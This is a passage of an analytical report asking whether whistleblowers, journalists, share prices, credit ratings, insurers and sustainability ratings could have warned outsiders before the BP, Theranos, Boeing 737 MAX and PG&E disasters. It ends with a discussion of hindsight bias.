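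A warning about one facility is evidence about another only if both could fail for the same reason. Abbott said BP let work go ahead without the proper engineering approval, and the presidential commission later found a similar lack of formal checks at Macondo. Abbott also said that in more than 30 years he had never seen such disregard for procedures at another company. BP had dismissed him and he stood to gain from his lawsuit, but his comparison was still a reason to examine BP's other Gulf projects more closely. It was not a reason to expect a blowout that spring. If the Macondo well had not blown out, people would probably remember his warning about Atlantis as a false alarm.

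### Two letters about Theranos

Tyler Shultz worked at Theranos for eight months. His grandfather, former Secretary of State George Shultz, was on its board. In early 2014, laboratory staff ran the same proficiency-testing samples on the company's Edison machines and on commercial ones, and got different results for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and prostate cancer. Balwani told them to report only the commercial machines' results. Theranos was using Edisons for those four tests on patients, and federal rules require a laboratory to handle proficiency samples the same way as patients' blood (Carreyrou, 2015, *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology*).

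In March 2014 Shultz described this to New York State's public-health laboratory under the alias Colin Ramirez. An official replied that it sounded like a form of cheating. On April 11 he emailed Holmes under his own name, complaining that Theranos had doctored research and ignored failed quality checks. Holmes forwarded the email to Balwani, who belittled Shultz's understanding of math and laboratory science, according to KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos*.

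Shultz's warning was specific about what was wrong at Theranos. New York forwarded his complaint to CMS, the federal laboratory regulator, but the inspection that exposed the laboratory's problems did not begin until the autumn of 2015. The public learned of the complaint from Carreyrou's article that October, and learned in November 2016 that Shultz had made it, as Longreads' *Theranos Whistleblower Shook the Company and His Family* (2016) recounts.

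Erika Cheung, who had worked in the Theranos laboratory, wrote directly to CMS in September 2015. Inspectors arrived within days, according to Carreyrou's book. They found the failures that led CMS to revoke the laboratory's certificate. Cheung had the advantage of writing to the agency that could close the laboratory, while a reporter was also asking questions.

The inspectors did not confirm everything the employees had alleged. Theranos pointed out that CMS had made no finding about cheating on proficiency tests. The most serious failures the inspectors found were in hematology and did not involve the Edison. The complaints were useful mainly because they led inspectors to examine the lab themselves.

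### How often employees expose wrongdoing

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), the best-known count of who exposes corporate fraud, covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. In health care, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The paper attributes this difference to the False Claims Act, because much health care fraud is against the government and whistleblowers can receive a share of the money recovered.

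The gap suggests that employees in other industries often know about fraud and keep quiet. But the sample includes only exposed frauds, so it cannot show how many stayed hidden. The finding is also more relevant to Theranos than to an unsafe refinery or airplane, where employees may disagree about whether anything is wrong.

Most employees who report a problem do so inside the company. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, examined nearly two million internal reports by employees of American companies. Companies with more reports later had fewer lawsuits and paid less in fines and settlements. One explanation is that employees speak up where they expect managers to listen, and those managers fix problems before they grow. The study could not rule out that other differences between the companies explained the result, but it gives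 good reason not to treat a large number of complaints as a sign of danger. An outsider would need to know what managers did about them.

### Why silence tells outsiders little

Employees who speak up often suffer for it. Of the whistleblowing employees Dyck, Morse and Zingales could identify, 82 percent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Richard Kucera, who checked engines at GE Aviation on the FAA's behalf, told the Senate committee that GE threatened to fire him after he found 20 to 30 discrepancies in a new engine. Congress extended federal whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers in December 2020, after both MAX crashes.

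Confidentiality agreements make talking to outsiders even riskier. Theranos's lawyers accused Shultz of revealing trade secrets, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on legal fees, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. The company also threatened to sue the widow of one of its scientists after she spoke to Carreyrou. An employee who saw this would have had good reason to stay quiet, even about serious problems in the laboratory.

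Many people report problems only to the company itself. In Boeing's 2016 survey of employees who did certification work for the FAA, 39 percent said they had experienced undue influence, but Boeing did not publish the result. About a dozen doctors and nurses complained to Theranos about test results between late 2013 and late 2014. When Carreyrou asked Arizona's attorney general, its health department and the Better Business Bureau, all three said they had received no complaints about the company.

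## What journalists reported before the worst outcomes

Most of the celebrated reporting on these companies appeared after people had died. Carreyrou's investigation of Theranos was better timed, but it still appeared two years after the company began testing customers. The table lists the date of each main story beside the harm it might have prevented.

| Published | Subject | Timing |
|---|---|---|
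| May 2010 | BP's refinery citations | A few weeks after the Macondo blowout |
| September 2014 | Boeing's 787 factory | Four years before the first MAX crash, but about another airplane |
| December 2014 | A profile of Elizabeth Holmes | While Theranos was testing customers, ten months before Carreyrou's first article |
| October 2015 | Theranos's laboratory | Two years after testing began, but before Walgreens expanded it nationwide |
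| September 2018 | Disorder at the 737 factory | Seven weeks before the first MAX crash |
| November 2018 | MCAS and its single sensor | Four months before the second MAX crash |
| February 2019 | Delayed work on PG&E's Caribou-Palermo line | Three months after the Camp Fire |
| March 2019 | How the FAA came to approve MCAS | One week after the second MAX crash |

### A hidden camera at the 787 factory

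In September 2014 Al Jazeera (2014) released *Broken Dreams*, a film about the 787. A worker at Boeing's South Carolina factory had contacted the network. Its reporters obtained internal documents and hidden-camera footage in which 10 of 15 employees said they would not fly on the airplane, according to Charleston City Paper (2014). AVweb reported that some workers said the schedule came before safety and quality.

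Boeing accused the producers of distorting facts and relying on anonymous sources who wanted to harm the company, according to TradeArabia's *Boeing slams Al Jazeera 'Broken Dreams' documentary*. The Seattle Times thought the film produced "more heat than light," though it found some of the questions it raised troubling. In *September 2014 Letter*, the aviation analyst Aboulafia (2014) thought the worker interviews were the only really new part, and useful as a comment on Boeing's workforce. But he trusted Boeing's and the FAA's checks, and said he would keep flying on 787s.

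The fifteen people were a small sample and were not chosen at random. The film was also about a different airplane, as Boeing was still developing the MAX. Its wider argument has held up better. The producers blamed managers too eager for Wall Street returns and a regulator too close to the company, according to IRE (2014), an association of investigative reporters. The FAA later left too much of the MAX's certification to Boeing. A viewer in 2014 could have learned to distrust the FAA's approval of Boeing's airplanes in general, but could not have learned about MCAS.

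### Questions to Boeing before the second crash

After the Lion Air crash, outsiders could read that MCAS relied on one sensor, and pilots' unions at American and Southwest criticized Boeing for leaving MCAS out of the manuals. On March 17, 2019, Dominic Gates of The Seattle Times gave the missing explanation of why the FAA had approved the system, in an article reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Dominic Gates, Steve Miletich, Mike Baker and Lewis Kamb* (2020).

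Current and former engineers had told Gates about the safety analysis that Boeing gave the FAA. In it, Boeing said that MCAS could tilt the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees each time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests. FAA engineers first saw the higher figure in a bulletin that Boeing sent to airlines after the Lion Air crash. Only someone who had seen both the analysis and the bulletin would have noticed that the numbers didn't match.

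Boeing had also failed to consider that MCAS could start again each time a pilot corrected it. Two uncorrected cycles were enough to move the tail to its limit. Boeing still rated a failure during an extreme maneuver as "hazardous," one level below catastrophic. A hazardous failure must have a less than one in 10 million chance of occurring, which normally requires at least two sensors. MCAS relied on one, so it fell short of the usual standard even on Boeing's mistaken figures.

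Gates's sources had spoken to him before the second crash, and he sent the specifics to Boeing and the FAA on March 6, four days before it. The FAA replied on March 15 and Boeing on March 16, after the aircraft had been grounded. Publishing on March 6 would probably not have saved the Ethiopian Airlines flight, because regulators or airlines would have had to ground the MAX within four days. The FAA had been content to wait for new software since December. The same article in early December might have made it much harder for the FAA to wait, but Gates could not have written it until engineers were willing to talk.

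The newspaper won a Pulitzer Prize for this article and others that followed. In one from May 2019, Gates and Mike Baker described a senior engineer who had insisted on stricter tests of the fire-suppression system around the MAX's engines. Boeing removed him from the program in 2016, and the public learned of it three years later.

### What admiring articles about Theranos relied on

The *Wall Street Journal* itself helped make Holmes famous. Carreyrou told Michigan Public (2018) that one of the paper's opinion writers interviewed her in August 2013 and took her claims at face value. In June 2014, *Fortune* put her on its cover for Roger Parloff's article *This CEO is out for blood* (2014). Parloff later explained how he came to write that Theranos offered 200 tests without a syringe.

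Parloff (2015) writes in *How Theranos Misled Me* that Theranos's online menu listed 214 tests when he finished his research, and that he assumed the company had adapted all of them to its own device. Theranos had shown him what looked like validation studies for scores of tests, but he lacked the expertise to judge them. He had also heard that some customers had needed blood drawn from a vein. Holmes told him that drawing blood this way helped the company handle the volume of samples. When he asked how, he was told it was a trade secret.

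Parloff had this exchange in his notes but left it out of his June 2014 article, which gave readers the company's version. The exchange could have been one of the best public clues to the fraud. He believes Theranos misled him intentionally, but he also blames himself for not pressing harder.

Ken Auletta's profile in *The New Yorker* that December was more careful. He called Holmes's explanation of her machines "comically vague" and quoted her as saying that "a chemistry is performed so that a chemical reaction occurs." He noted that Theranos had published little peer-reviewed data. According to MedCity News' *The New Yorker on the promise, the secrecy and the challenges*, a former FDA official told him that a health test is more consequential than a consumer product and has to be clinically valid. Holmes answered that there had been "tens" of audits and outside comparisons, and pointed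 him to a pilot study she had coauthored.

Auletta does not seem to have suspected fraud. According to one viewer's notes on NBC's *Interview with Ken Auletta* (2014), Auletta called Holmes "the real deal," though too secretive. He had published the evidence for doubt, but only readers who knew about blood testing acted on it.

### How Carreyrou reached the laboratory director

One of those readers, Missouri pathologist Adam Clapper, wrote on his blog that month that he would be skeptical of Theranos's claims "until proven otherwise," according to Dark Daily. The post attracted Richard Fuisz, a medical inventor who had lost a patent fight with Holmes. Fuisz had just made contact with Theranos's former laboratory director, who alleged serious wrongdoing.

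Clapper passed this on to Carreyrou, who had interviewed him for a series on Medicare fraud. Carreyrou had already found the profile odd because, after ten years of covering medicine, he doubted that a 19-year-old with no medical training could have transformed blood testing. He knew that Fuisz had a grudge, but a colleague had used Fuisz as a source for front-page stories two decades earlier. Carreyrou told Knowledge at Wharton that he would have been more skeptical if Fuisz had not led him to someone with firsthand knowledge.

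The director, Adam Rosendorff, began talking to Carreyrou in February 2015. Carreyrou then spent months checking his account with other former employees, some of whom showed him documents. He also knocked on doctors' doors around Phoenix, where Theranos was selling its tests, and searched Yelp reviews. *Don't believe the hype* (Vesely, 2018) reports that he found a family practitioner's complaint about Theranos on Yelp. One of the practitioner's patients had spent four hours in an emergency room and paid $3,000 of her own money because of an abnormal result that new tests contradicted.

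The Yelp review was a published warning, although most businesses get a few bad reviews. Another public clue appeared during Carreyrou's reporting, when Theranos deleted its website's claim that many of its tests needed only a few drops of blood. The company's general counsel told Carreyrou that it had made such changes for "marketing accuracy."

Parloff had much better access to Theranos than Carreyrou, who never got an interview with Holmes. Carreyrou succeeded because he started with a specialist's doubts and could check them with people who had worked in the laboratory. Other specialists had doubts too. Dark Daily reported that Benjamin Mazer, a pathologist at Yale, has argued that the coverage would have been less fawning if reporters had consulted pathologists.

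But the sequence also depended on luck. Carreyrou has said he is almost certain he would not have pursued Theranos without Clapper's call, though he also thinks someone would have exposed the company eventually.

### Pressure from Theranos's lawyers

Within weeks of Carreyrou's first contact with his main source, lawyers from David Boies's firm were threatening that source, according to Burns (2018), *When pursuing investigative pieces, Wall Street Journal reporter suggests getting legal advice*. According to the *Journal*'s own account in Bosse (2016), *How they did it*, Balwani flew to Phoenix, where doctors said he pressed them to take back what they had told the newspaper. Theranos asked some of the doctors and patients to sign statements saying that the *Journal* had misrepresented them, and two signed while one refused.

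Theranos put off Carreyrou's requests for an interview and a laboratory tour for about two months. It then sent seven people, including four lawyers and an opposition researcher, to the newsroom for a five-hour meeting. The lawyers accused the paper of holding trade secrets, according to a *Vanity Fair* account quoted by Talking Biz News. The threats continued for another four months before the article ran.

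Boies also sent a letter of more than 20 pages, in which he demanded that the *Journal* keep records that would be relevant "in any lawsuit." *The WSJ's coverage of Theranos and the company attorney* (Roush, 2018) quotes Boies as saying he wrote it to persuade, not to threaten. The letter may have had some effect, since the article left out the romance between Holmes and Balwani, which Carreyrou had discovered.

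Carreyrou had brought in the newspaper's lawyer early, so the *Journal*'s lawyers already knew the evidence before the confrontation. Clapper could hardly have defended his blog against the same campaign. The absence of critical articles about a secretive company with expensive lawyers is therefore little reassurance to an outsider.

Carreyrou's investigation may have had effects before it was published. Holmes's defense lawyers complained that he had prodded sources to contact regulators, and Erika Cheung wrote to CMS a month before his first article. The exposure came too late for many patients, since Theranos eventually voided nearly a million test results, but Walgreens never expanded the service nationwide.

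### PG&E and BP in the newspapers

The press had covered serious trouble at PG&E and BP before their later disasters. Newspapers reported PG&E's felony convictions in 2016 and BP's record fine in 2009, and reporters had heard from BP's Alaskan workers about corrosion. Readers of the stories about the convictions and the fine learned what a jury or regulator had already decided, but not which power line or well might fail next.

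The *Wall Street Journal*'s articles on the Caribou-Palermo line were much more specific, but Katherine Blunt and Russell Gold wrote them after the Camp Fire. They drew on federal filings and on records they requested from the Forest Service, whose land the line crosses. The figure of 49 towers that needed replacing came from memos PG&E sent the agency in 2017 and early 2018. PG&E also wrote in the memos that 57 towers needed new hardware and wire "due to age and integrity," according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, which reprints the articles. A reporter could have requested these memos before the fire.

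A 2017 email from a PG&E land planner to the Forest Service weakens the company's claim that the delayed project was only about ground clearance. PG&E told ABC7 News that the work was "not maintenance-related," but the planner had called it "planned maintenance" and listed new structures, wires and insulators. The project did not, however, include the tower that failed.

Before the fire, a reporter would have had little reason to pick out this line. PG&E's annual transmission filings often exceeded 1,500 pages, and in 2018 the company gave nearly 600 other projects a higher risk score. Blunt and Gold knew which line to look up because they were reporting after the fire. The Center for Public Integrity's count of BP's refinery citations has the same limitation, since it was published after the blowout, when BP was already the obvious company to examine.

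### How often the press is first

Miller (2006), in *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud*, examined how often the press reported fraud before the authorities did. The SEC confirmed 263 accounting frauds between 1987 and 2002, and the press had alleged 75 of them before the company or the SEC said anything, according to CJR's *How often does the press beat the SEC to accounting fraud stories?* (2007). Most of those stories repeated allegations from analysts or lawsuits. Reporters' own investigations came first in only about 10 percent of the 263 cases.

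Herb Greenberg, a columnist at the *San Francisco Chronicle*, found one fraud by calling the number in an advertisement for discounted computer equipment. The seller was quietly liquidating a line of business while announcing strong results. Share prices fell by an average of 12.6 percent after original reports like his, but hardly moved after stories based on public information. A reporter's new evidence therefore deserves more attention from investors than another article about a known lawsuit.

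*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) credits employees with exposing 17 percent of the alleged frauds it counted and the media with 13 percent, or 24 percent if cases with larger settlements and fines count for more. It credits the media only when an article does not attribute its information to someone else. Carreyrou's investigation of Theranos would therefore count as exposure by employees, so the media figure understates how much reporters contribute.

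Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* that only a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. If the 13 percent applies to those detected frauds, the press is first to expose roughly one in 25 of all frauds at large companies. Neither this estimate nor Miller's count includes articles that accused honest companies, so neither can be used to work out how often a critical story is right.

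A local newspaper's presence may also prevent some violations. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) found that violations at nearby facilities of listed companies rose 1.1 percent after a paper closed, while penalties rose 15.2 percent. According to Good Jobs First, the sample covered 33 closures and included workplace safety, environmental and fraud cases. The much larger rise in penalties suggests that the offenses became more serious. The study counted only violations that regulators had recorded, so it would miss any that went unnoticed after the paper closed.

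## Whether share prices, credit ratings and insurers registered the danger

Watching share prices would mostly have failed to alert an outsider to the danger in these cases. The main exception was PG&E in 2018, when lenders and insurers were charging heavily for wildfire risk, but they were largely reacting to the previous year's fires. Investors do have a stronger motive than reporters to find trouble early, because they can sell before others do or bet on a fall. If enough of them looked into a company's safety, its share price might drop before anything broke.

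### Why a dangerous company's shares can stay high

If a disaster would take a fifth off a company's value and has a one in a hundred chance of happening this year, that danger should lower the share price by 0.2 percent. An investor who learns that the chance is really two in a hundred has reason to value the shares another 0.2 percent lower. Shares in large companies often move by more than 1 percent in a day, so nobody watching the price would notice a change that small. The effect would be several times larger if investors expected the extra danger to last for years, but other news could still hide it.

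Shareholders also don't bear all the losses from a disaster. They can lose only what they paid for their shares, and lenders, customers or victims bear any further losses. The law can also limit shareholders' losses. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 generally capped a company's liability for damage from an offshore spill at $75 million plus cleanup costs. After the Macondo blowout, BP had to address in court how that limit applied.

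### Boeing's record share price between the crashes

Boeing's shares fell 6.6 percent when the Lion Air aircraft crashed in October 2018, partly because of the accident, according to IG's *Boeing's shares plunge 9% after Ethiopian Airlines' plane crash*. In November they fell for 11 straight trading days, according to Schaeffer's Investment Research's *Boeing Stock Retreats from Call-Heavy Strike After 737 Crash* (2019). The public was learning about MCAS that month, but the stock market was also weak. On March 1, 2019, nine days before the second crash, the shares reached a record $446.01. IG attributed that year's gains to hopes for trade talks between the United States and China and to Boeing's record sales.

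Jasper and Johnsson (2019) reported that Boeing's shares had their biggest two-day fall in almost a decade after the second crash. By March 12 the company was worth over $40 billion, or about 15 percent, less than at its peak. Yet 21 Wall Street analysts still recommended buying the shares and only two recommended selling, according to Business Insider's *Boeing's market value has plunged by $40 billion from its 2019 peak* (2019).

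Investors had known since November that MCAS relied on one sensor, but this gave them little reason to sell. The FAA's internal estimate implied about a 1 percent chance of another crash that winter. If a crash would cost shareholders 15 percent, the expected loss was about 67 cents on a $446 share. If the risk was 25 times higher, because pilots reacted more slowly than the FAA assumed, the expected loss was about $17. The shares had gained far more than that since New Year, and Boeing had been buying them. A passenger had much more at stake than an investor, so a record share price should not have reassured anyone about flying on the MAX.

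### BP's lenders and insurers

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a company is to repay its debts. At the end of 2009, Moody's rated BP Aa1, its second-highest grade, and S&P rated it AA, its third-highest, both with a stable outlook. A smaller agency, DBRS (2010), kept BP at its second-highest grade until June 9, seven weeks after the Macondo blowout. It had put the rating under review only a week earlier.

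These high ratings were reasonable judgments of the ability to repay debt. BP agreed that June to set up a $20 billion claims fund, but its operations had brought in $27.7 billion in cash the year before. A company that rich can have a terrible accident and still repay its lenders, so they have little reason to study its wells.

The stock market also did not react strongly to three earlier incidents at BP's Grangemouth site in 2000, according to *Lee Coppack discusses BP's approach to risk and insurance*, an article from about 2004. The British investigator in charge had said that only good fortune prevented deaths. Jon Rigby, an energy analyst at Commerzbank, told Coppack that he did not think any event could damage an oil major by itself, though a poor response to one might. He thought that oil and gas prices and the dollar influenced the shares most.

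An insurer might have looked harder at BP's refineries and wells, since it would have had to pay for an accident, but BP bought very little outside insurance. Large oil companies usually insured big losses and absorbed small ones. BP abandoned that policy in the early 1990s, as *Corporate Insurance Strategy* (Doherty and Smith 2020, first published in 1993) explains. By the time of Coppack's article, BP bought only the cover that a law or contract required. Its insurance manager saw no point in passing risks to a company smaller and financially weaker than BP.

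This policy made financial sense, but it meant that few outside insurers stood to lose money if BP had an accident. Simon Boxall of the insurance broker Marsh told Coppack that buying insurance helps discipline how a company manages risk. Brokers profit from selling insurance, but his point is plausible. A week after the Texas City explosion, Insurance Insider's *BP's strategy will limit industry bill* reported that most of the liabilities would stay with BP.

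BP had a captive called Jupiter, an insurer it had set up to cover its own risks. After the Macondo blowout, Jupiter set aside $700 million, the most its policy would pay, according to Claims Journal's *Best Lowers Ratings on BP Captive Jupiter; Outlook Remains Negative* (2010). BP had to bear losses above that amount, as the actuarial firm Milliman pointed out. BP was therefore largely insuring itself, and outsiders would have learned little about the danger from a premium that one part of BP charged another.

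Insurers could have covered only a fraction of the loss. King (2010), in *Liability and Financial Responsibility Issues Related to Offshore Oil Production*, told senators that the world market could supply an offshore operator with roughly $1.5 billion of liability cover. BP's two partners in the well had reportedly bought private insurance, and their insurers faced about $1.4 billion in pollution claims. Those insurers had a reason to ask about the well, but insurance contracts are usually private, so an outsider could not have looked up their premiums.

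### PG&E's ratings before and after the fires

PG&E's lenders had more to fear from an accident than BP's did. Under a doctrine called inverse condemnation, California courts can make a utility pay for property damage from fires its equipment starts, even if the utility was not negligent.

After the San Bruno explosion, Fitch Ratings (2011) lowered PG&E's credit rating because of the ongoing investigations. It still believed the company could absorb any reasonable worst case and keep a rating of BBB+, three steps above speculative grade, or junk. This was a fair judgment about the pipeline explosion, which led to a $1.6 billion penalty. But in January 2019 PG&E estimated that its wildfire liabilities could exceed $30 billion.

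Moody's downgraded all three of California's large private utilities in September 2018, two months before the Camp Fire, according to the San Diego Union-Tribune's *Credit rating agency downgrades SDG&E on wildfire concerns*. InsuranceNewsNet's *Credit ratings agency downgrades SDG&E and other California utilities over wildfire concerns* reports that Moody's gave inverse condemnation, part of the state's liability law, as a main reason. The downgrades were a public warning that fires could ruin a California utility, but because they were mostly about liability law, they gave outsiders little help in deciding which utility had the worst-maintained lines.

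The agencies also failed to foresee how quickly PG&E would collapse. A week after the Camp Fire began, S&P cut the company to BBB-, the lowest grade above junk, because it still expected politicians and regulators to support PG&E. On January 7, 2019, it cut the rating five more steps, to B, and on January 29 PG&E filed for bankruptcy. In *PG&E And The Year Of ESG And Sustainable Finance* (2019), S&P Global Ratings blamed growing public anger and new allegations that PG&E had falsified gas safety records, which had cost the company some of its political support.

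PG&E's shares lost about 60 percent of their value in the three months to early January 2019, KQED reported. Investors already knew in October about the 2017 fires and the Moody's downgrade. The drop doesn't prove that they had ignored the danger, because a share price that fairly reflects a small chance of ruin will still collapse if the company is ruined.

### A bond that put a number on PG&E's fires

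In August 2018 PG&E obtained $200 million of wildfire cover through a catastrophe bond. Investors in such a bond put up cash, which a separate company holds in safe assets. They earn the return on those assets plus an extra payment, called the coupon, and get their cash back when the bond ends unless losses from a specified disaster pass a set level. In 2011 tornado losses passed one bond's $825 million threshold, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

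PG&E's bond, Cal Phoenix Re, covered claims from people whose property burned in fires that the company's equipment started. The terms come from the trade publication Artemis, including its later article *PG&E's wildfire cat bond cost it almost $27m per-year in premium*.

| Term | Figure |
|---|---|
| Investors' money at risk | $200 million |
| Losses at which investors began to pay | $1.25 billion |
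| Modeled chance of reaching that level in a year | 1.35 percent |
| Modeled expected loss per year | 1.01 percent, or about $2 million |
| Coupon first proposed | 6 to 6.5 percent |
| Coupon agreed | 7.5 percent, or $15 million a year |
| PG&E's full cost per year | $26.8 million |

The modeled annual chance of 1.35 percent means investors would expect to start paying about once in 74 years. At a coupon of 7.5 percent, they could have lost everything about once every 13 years and still broken even. Part of this gap is normal, since people who insure rare disasters charge extra for the risk of a sudden, large loss. This was also the first catastrophe bond to cover only wildfires, and it exposed investors to the costs of lawsuits. Artemis thought investors had asked for more because the risk was new. PG&E hoped to raise the total to $225 million but could not.

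The Camp Fire began three months after the bond was sold, and within weeks the bond was trading at distressed prices. *The Bond that Could Be Wiped Out by California's Wildfires* (Friedman, 2018) reported that investors would lose heavily if the state blamed PG&E. State investigators later blamed the company, and the damage far exceeded $1.75 billion, the upper limit of the losses the bond helped cover. Under those terms, investors would have lost their entire $200 million.

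One such loss does not prove that the bond was mispriced, because an event with a 1.35 percent chance sometimes happens. Suppose an investor had thought the model ten times as likely to be right as a rival model that put the yearly chance at 10 percent. A loss was about 7.4 times as likely under the rival model, so after the fire the investor should still have thought the original more likely to be right, but only by 10 to 7.4. Even an investor who switched to the rival model might not have thought the price wrong, since the coupon already paid for far more risk than the original model implied.

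The 2017 fires, which happened before anyone bought the bond, were stronger evidence against the model. Moody's later put PG&E's exposure to them at about $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *PG&E Credit Cut to Brink of Junk by Moody's on Wildfire Risk*. That was eight times the bond's threshold, although the state had not yet cleared PG&E of the Tubbs Fire. The odds of two bad years in a row would be about one in 5,500 if each year had an independent 1.35 percent chance of such losses, but the years were not independent, because a long drought makes fires worse for several years. Investors also knew about the 2017 fires when they bought the bond and may have wanted a higher coupon because of them.

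The bond was still the most specific price signal in any of these cases. The trade press reported its coupon before the Camp Fire, so readers could see that investors wanted over seven times the modeled loss to insure against PG&E's fires. But the bond covered the company's whole territory, so it gave the people of Paradise no specific warning.

Conventional insurance was expensive too. A Berkshire Hathaway company charged PG&E $136.5 million a year for its share of the liability cover, but Artemis found that figure in bankruptcy documents after the fire. PG&E had $1.4 billion of liability cover in November 2018, less than 5 percent of the liabilities it later estimated. *Financing Third Party Wildfire Damages* (2023) recommended that utilities combine commercial insurance with catastrophe bonds, their own reserves and a shared industry pool, which suggests that ordinary insurance could no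 longer cover a large fire. It also proposed that customers pay for cost-effective cover arranged before a fire, in which case higher premiums would give shareholders less reason to demand safer lines.

### Theranos had no public price to bet against

Theranos was private, so outsiders could not track its share price, and short sellers could not act on the doubts that Ioannidis and Diamandis published in 2015. A private company's valuation is usually the latest price per share multiplied by the total number of shares. Theranos's $9 billion valuation therefore reflected the views of people who had decided to buy. Robert Nelsen's firm had declined to invest, but this did not lower the valuation.

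A stock market listing would have forced Theranos to publish accounts and let skeptics profit by betting against its shares. It might not have exposed the fraud quickly, since many of the frauds in Miller's study of the press lasted for years even though the SEC oversaw the companies. But a high private valuation is weaker evidence than a high public one, because people who think it is too high can only decline to invest.

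### Sustainability ratings

Some agencies rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. These ratings should be more useful here than credit ratings because they take safety into account. Yet when the Macondo well blew out, BP was still in the Dow Jones Sustainability Indexes, which are meant to track the leading companies in this field. BP was removed on May 31, 2010 (Tickle, 2010, *BP Removed from Dow Jones Sustainability Indexes*). The index committee considered how severe the spill was and how badly BP had handled it, according to 3BL Media's *BP's chickens are finally coming home to roost*.

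Another index, FTSE4Good, removed BP that September, partly because of its "history of similar incidents," according to *BP excluded from FTSE4Good ethical index* (domain-b, 2010). Most of that history, including Texas City and the Alaskan spill, was public years before the blowout. *Ejecting BP and Anointing Halliburton* (Rudolf, 2010) notes that the Dow Jones index meanwhile admitted Halliburton, which had cemented the Macondo well.

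The rating firm MSCI did somewhat better with PG&E. In September 2017, a month before the wine country fires, it noted that a report commissioned by the state regulator had called the company's safety progress since San Bruno "uneven" and "disjointed." For five years MSCI had also scored PG&E between 0 and 1.1 out of 10 for managing its effects on land and communities. An outsider would have learned more from this score than from PG&E's overall rating of BBB, the middle of seven grades, in which the score counted for only 11 percent. MSCI raised the weight to 21 percent and cut the rating to BB in September 2018, according to its *Wildfire Engulf PG&E Corporation*.

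MSCI's downgrade came two months before the Camp Fire but, like Moody's downgrade, it was a response to the cost of the 2017 fires. RepRisk, a firm that sells early warnings, says it picked up such signals about Boeing in its case study *Boeing* (2019), which dates from the month of the second crash. To test these warnings, someone would have to count how many of all the companies RepRisk rated as badly as Boeing had a disaster.

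### How investors found the culprit after Challenger

Most research on accidents and share prices measures what happens after the event, including two studies of Boeing whose results would not have helped anyone predict an accident. Martins, Cró and Moutinho (2025) found that Boeing's shares fell around the dates of eight incidents involving its aircraft in early 2024. *The effects of negative reputational contagion on international airlines*, by Collings, Corbet and colleagues, found links around the time of the two MAX crashes between Boeing's share price and those of airlines with large MAX orders.

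The best-known case of investors identifying a fault followed the breakup of the space shuttle Challenger at 11:39 a.m. on January 28, 1986. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, tracked minute-by-minute trading in the shares of the four listed companies with major roles in the shuttle program. By 11:52, the New York Stock Exchange had halted trading in Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, because so many people were trying to sell. Its shares ended the day down 11.86 percent, while those of Lockheed, Martin Marietta and Rockwell fell by 2 to 3 percent. More than four months later, a presidential commission blamed seals in Morton Thiokol's boosters.

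Morton Thiokol also depended more on NASA than the other three companies, but Maloney and Mulherin calculated that this would explain a fall of only about 4.5 percent. The company lost about $200 million in market value that day, close to their estimate of what the accident eventually cost it. They could not work out how the information reached the market, and found no record of insiders selling that day. Investors had a one in four chance of picking the right company by luck.

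NASA had expressed concern about the seals as early as 1982, and three months before the accident Morton Thiokol asked a meeting of engineers for help with them. Its own engineers recommended a delay on the morning of the launch because of the cold. Yet its shares had not slipped before the accident, and a stockbroker's analysts were recommending the company the day before. People who knew about the seals had a strong reason to sell only once the shuttle exploded. Until then, they knew that a launch might go wrong, but 24 shuttle flights had already returned safely.

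## Hindsight bias, base rates and false alarms

After Challenger broke up, the earlier worries about its seals looked decisive. Psychologists have measured how much knowing an outcome distorts such judgments, and their results apply to every warning sign taken from a known disaster. Disasters are also so rare that most firms showing even a good warning sign will never have a disaster.

### How an ending changes the story

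Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, demonstrated hindsight bias with students at two Israeli universities. The students read short passages about unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the chance of each of four outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened. In one version, students who did not know the result gave the British a 34 percent chance of winning, while those told that the British had won put it at 57 percent. In all 24 such comparisons, students rated an outcome likelier when told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

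The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses." Students told of a British victory rated this fact 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, and those told of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.1. Like these students, an investigator who picks out the important memos after an explosion already knows the outcome.

Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have without knowing the result. The bias shrank only slightly, to 9.2 points. In a related study, students predicted what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When they later tried to recall their predictions, they overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had occurred. Investors who say they always doubted Theranos may therefore be sincerely misremembering, unless they wrote their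 doubts down at the time.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested a decision closer to those at BP and PG&E: whether to pay for a precaution that would probably turn out to be unnecessary. In the study, 76 Stanford students heard a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to be on duty through the winter and raise the bridge if debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would do $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth the money only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 percent.

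Of the students who heard the evidence as a planning hearing before any flood, 24 percent chose to hire the operator, compared with 57 percent of those who heard it as a trial after a flood and decided that the city should have hired one. The difference may partly reflect the setting, since people at a trial are inclined to blame someone. The experiment doesn't show which group was right. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that haven't yet caused harm, in which case the planners were too relaxed.

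### How large the bias is

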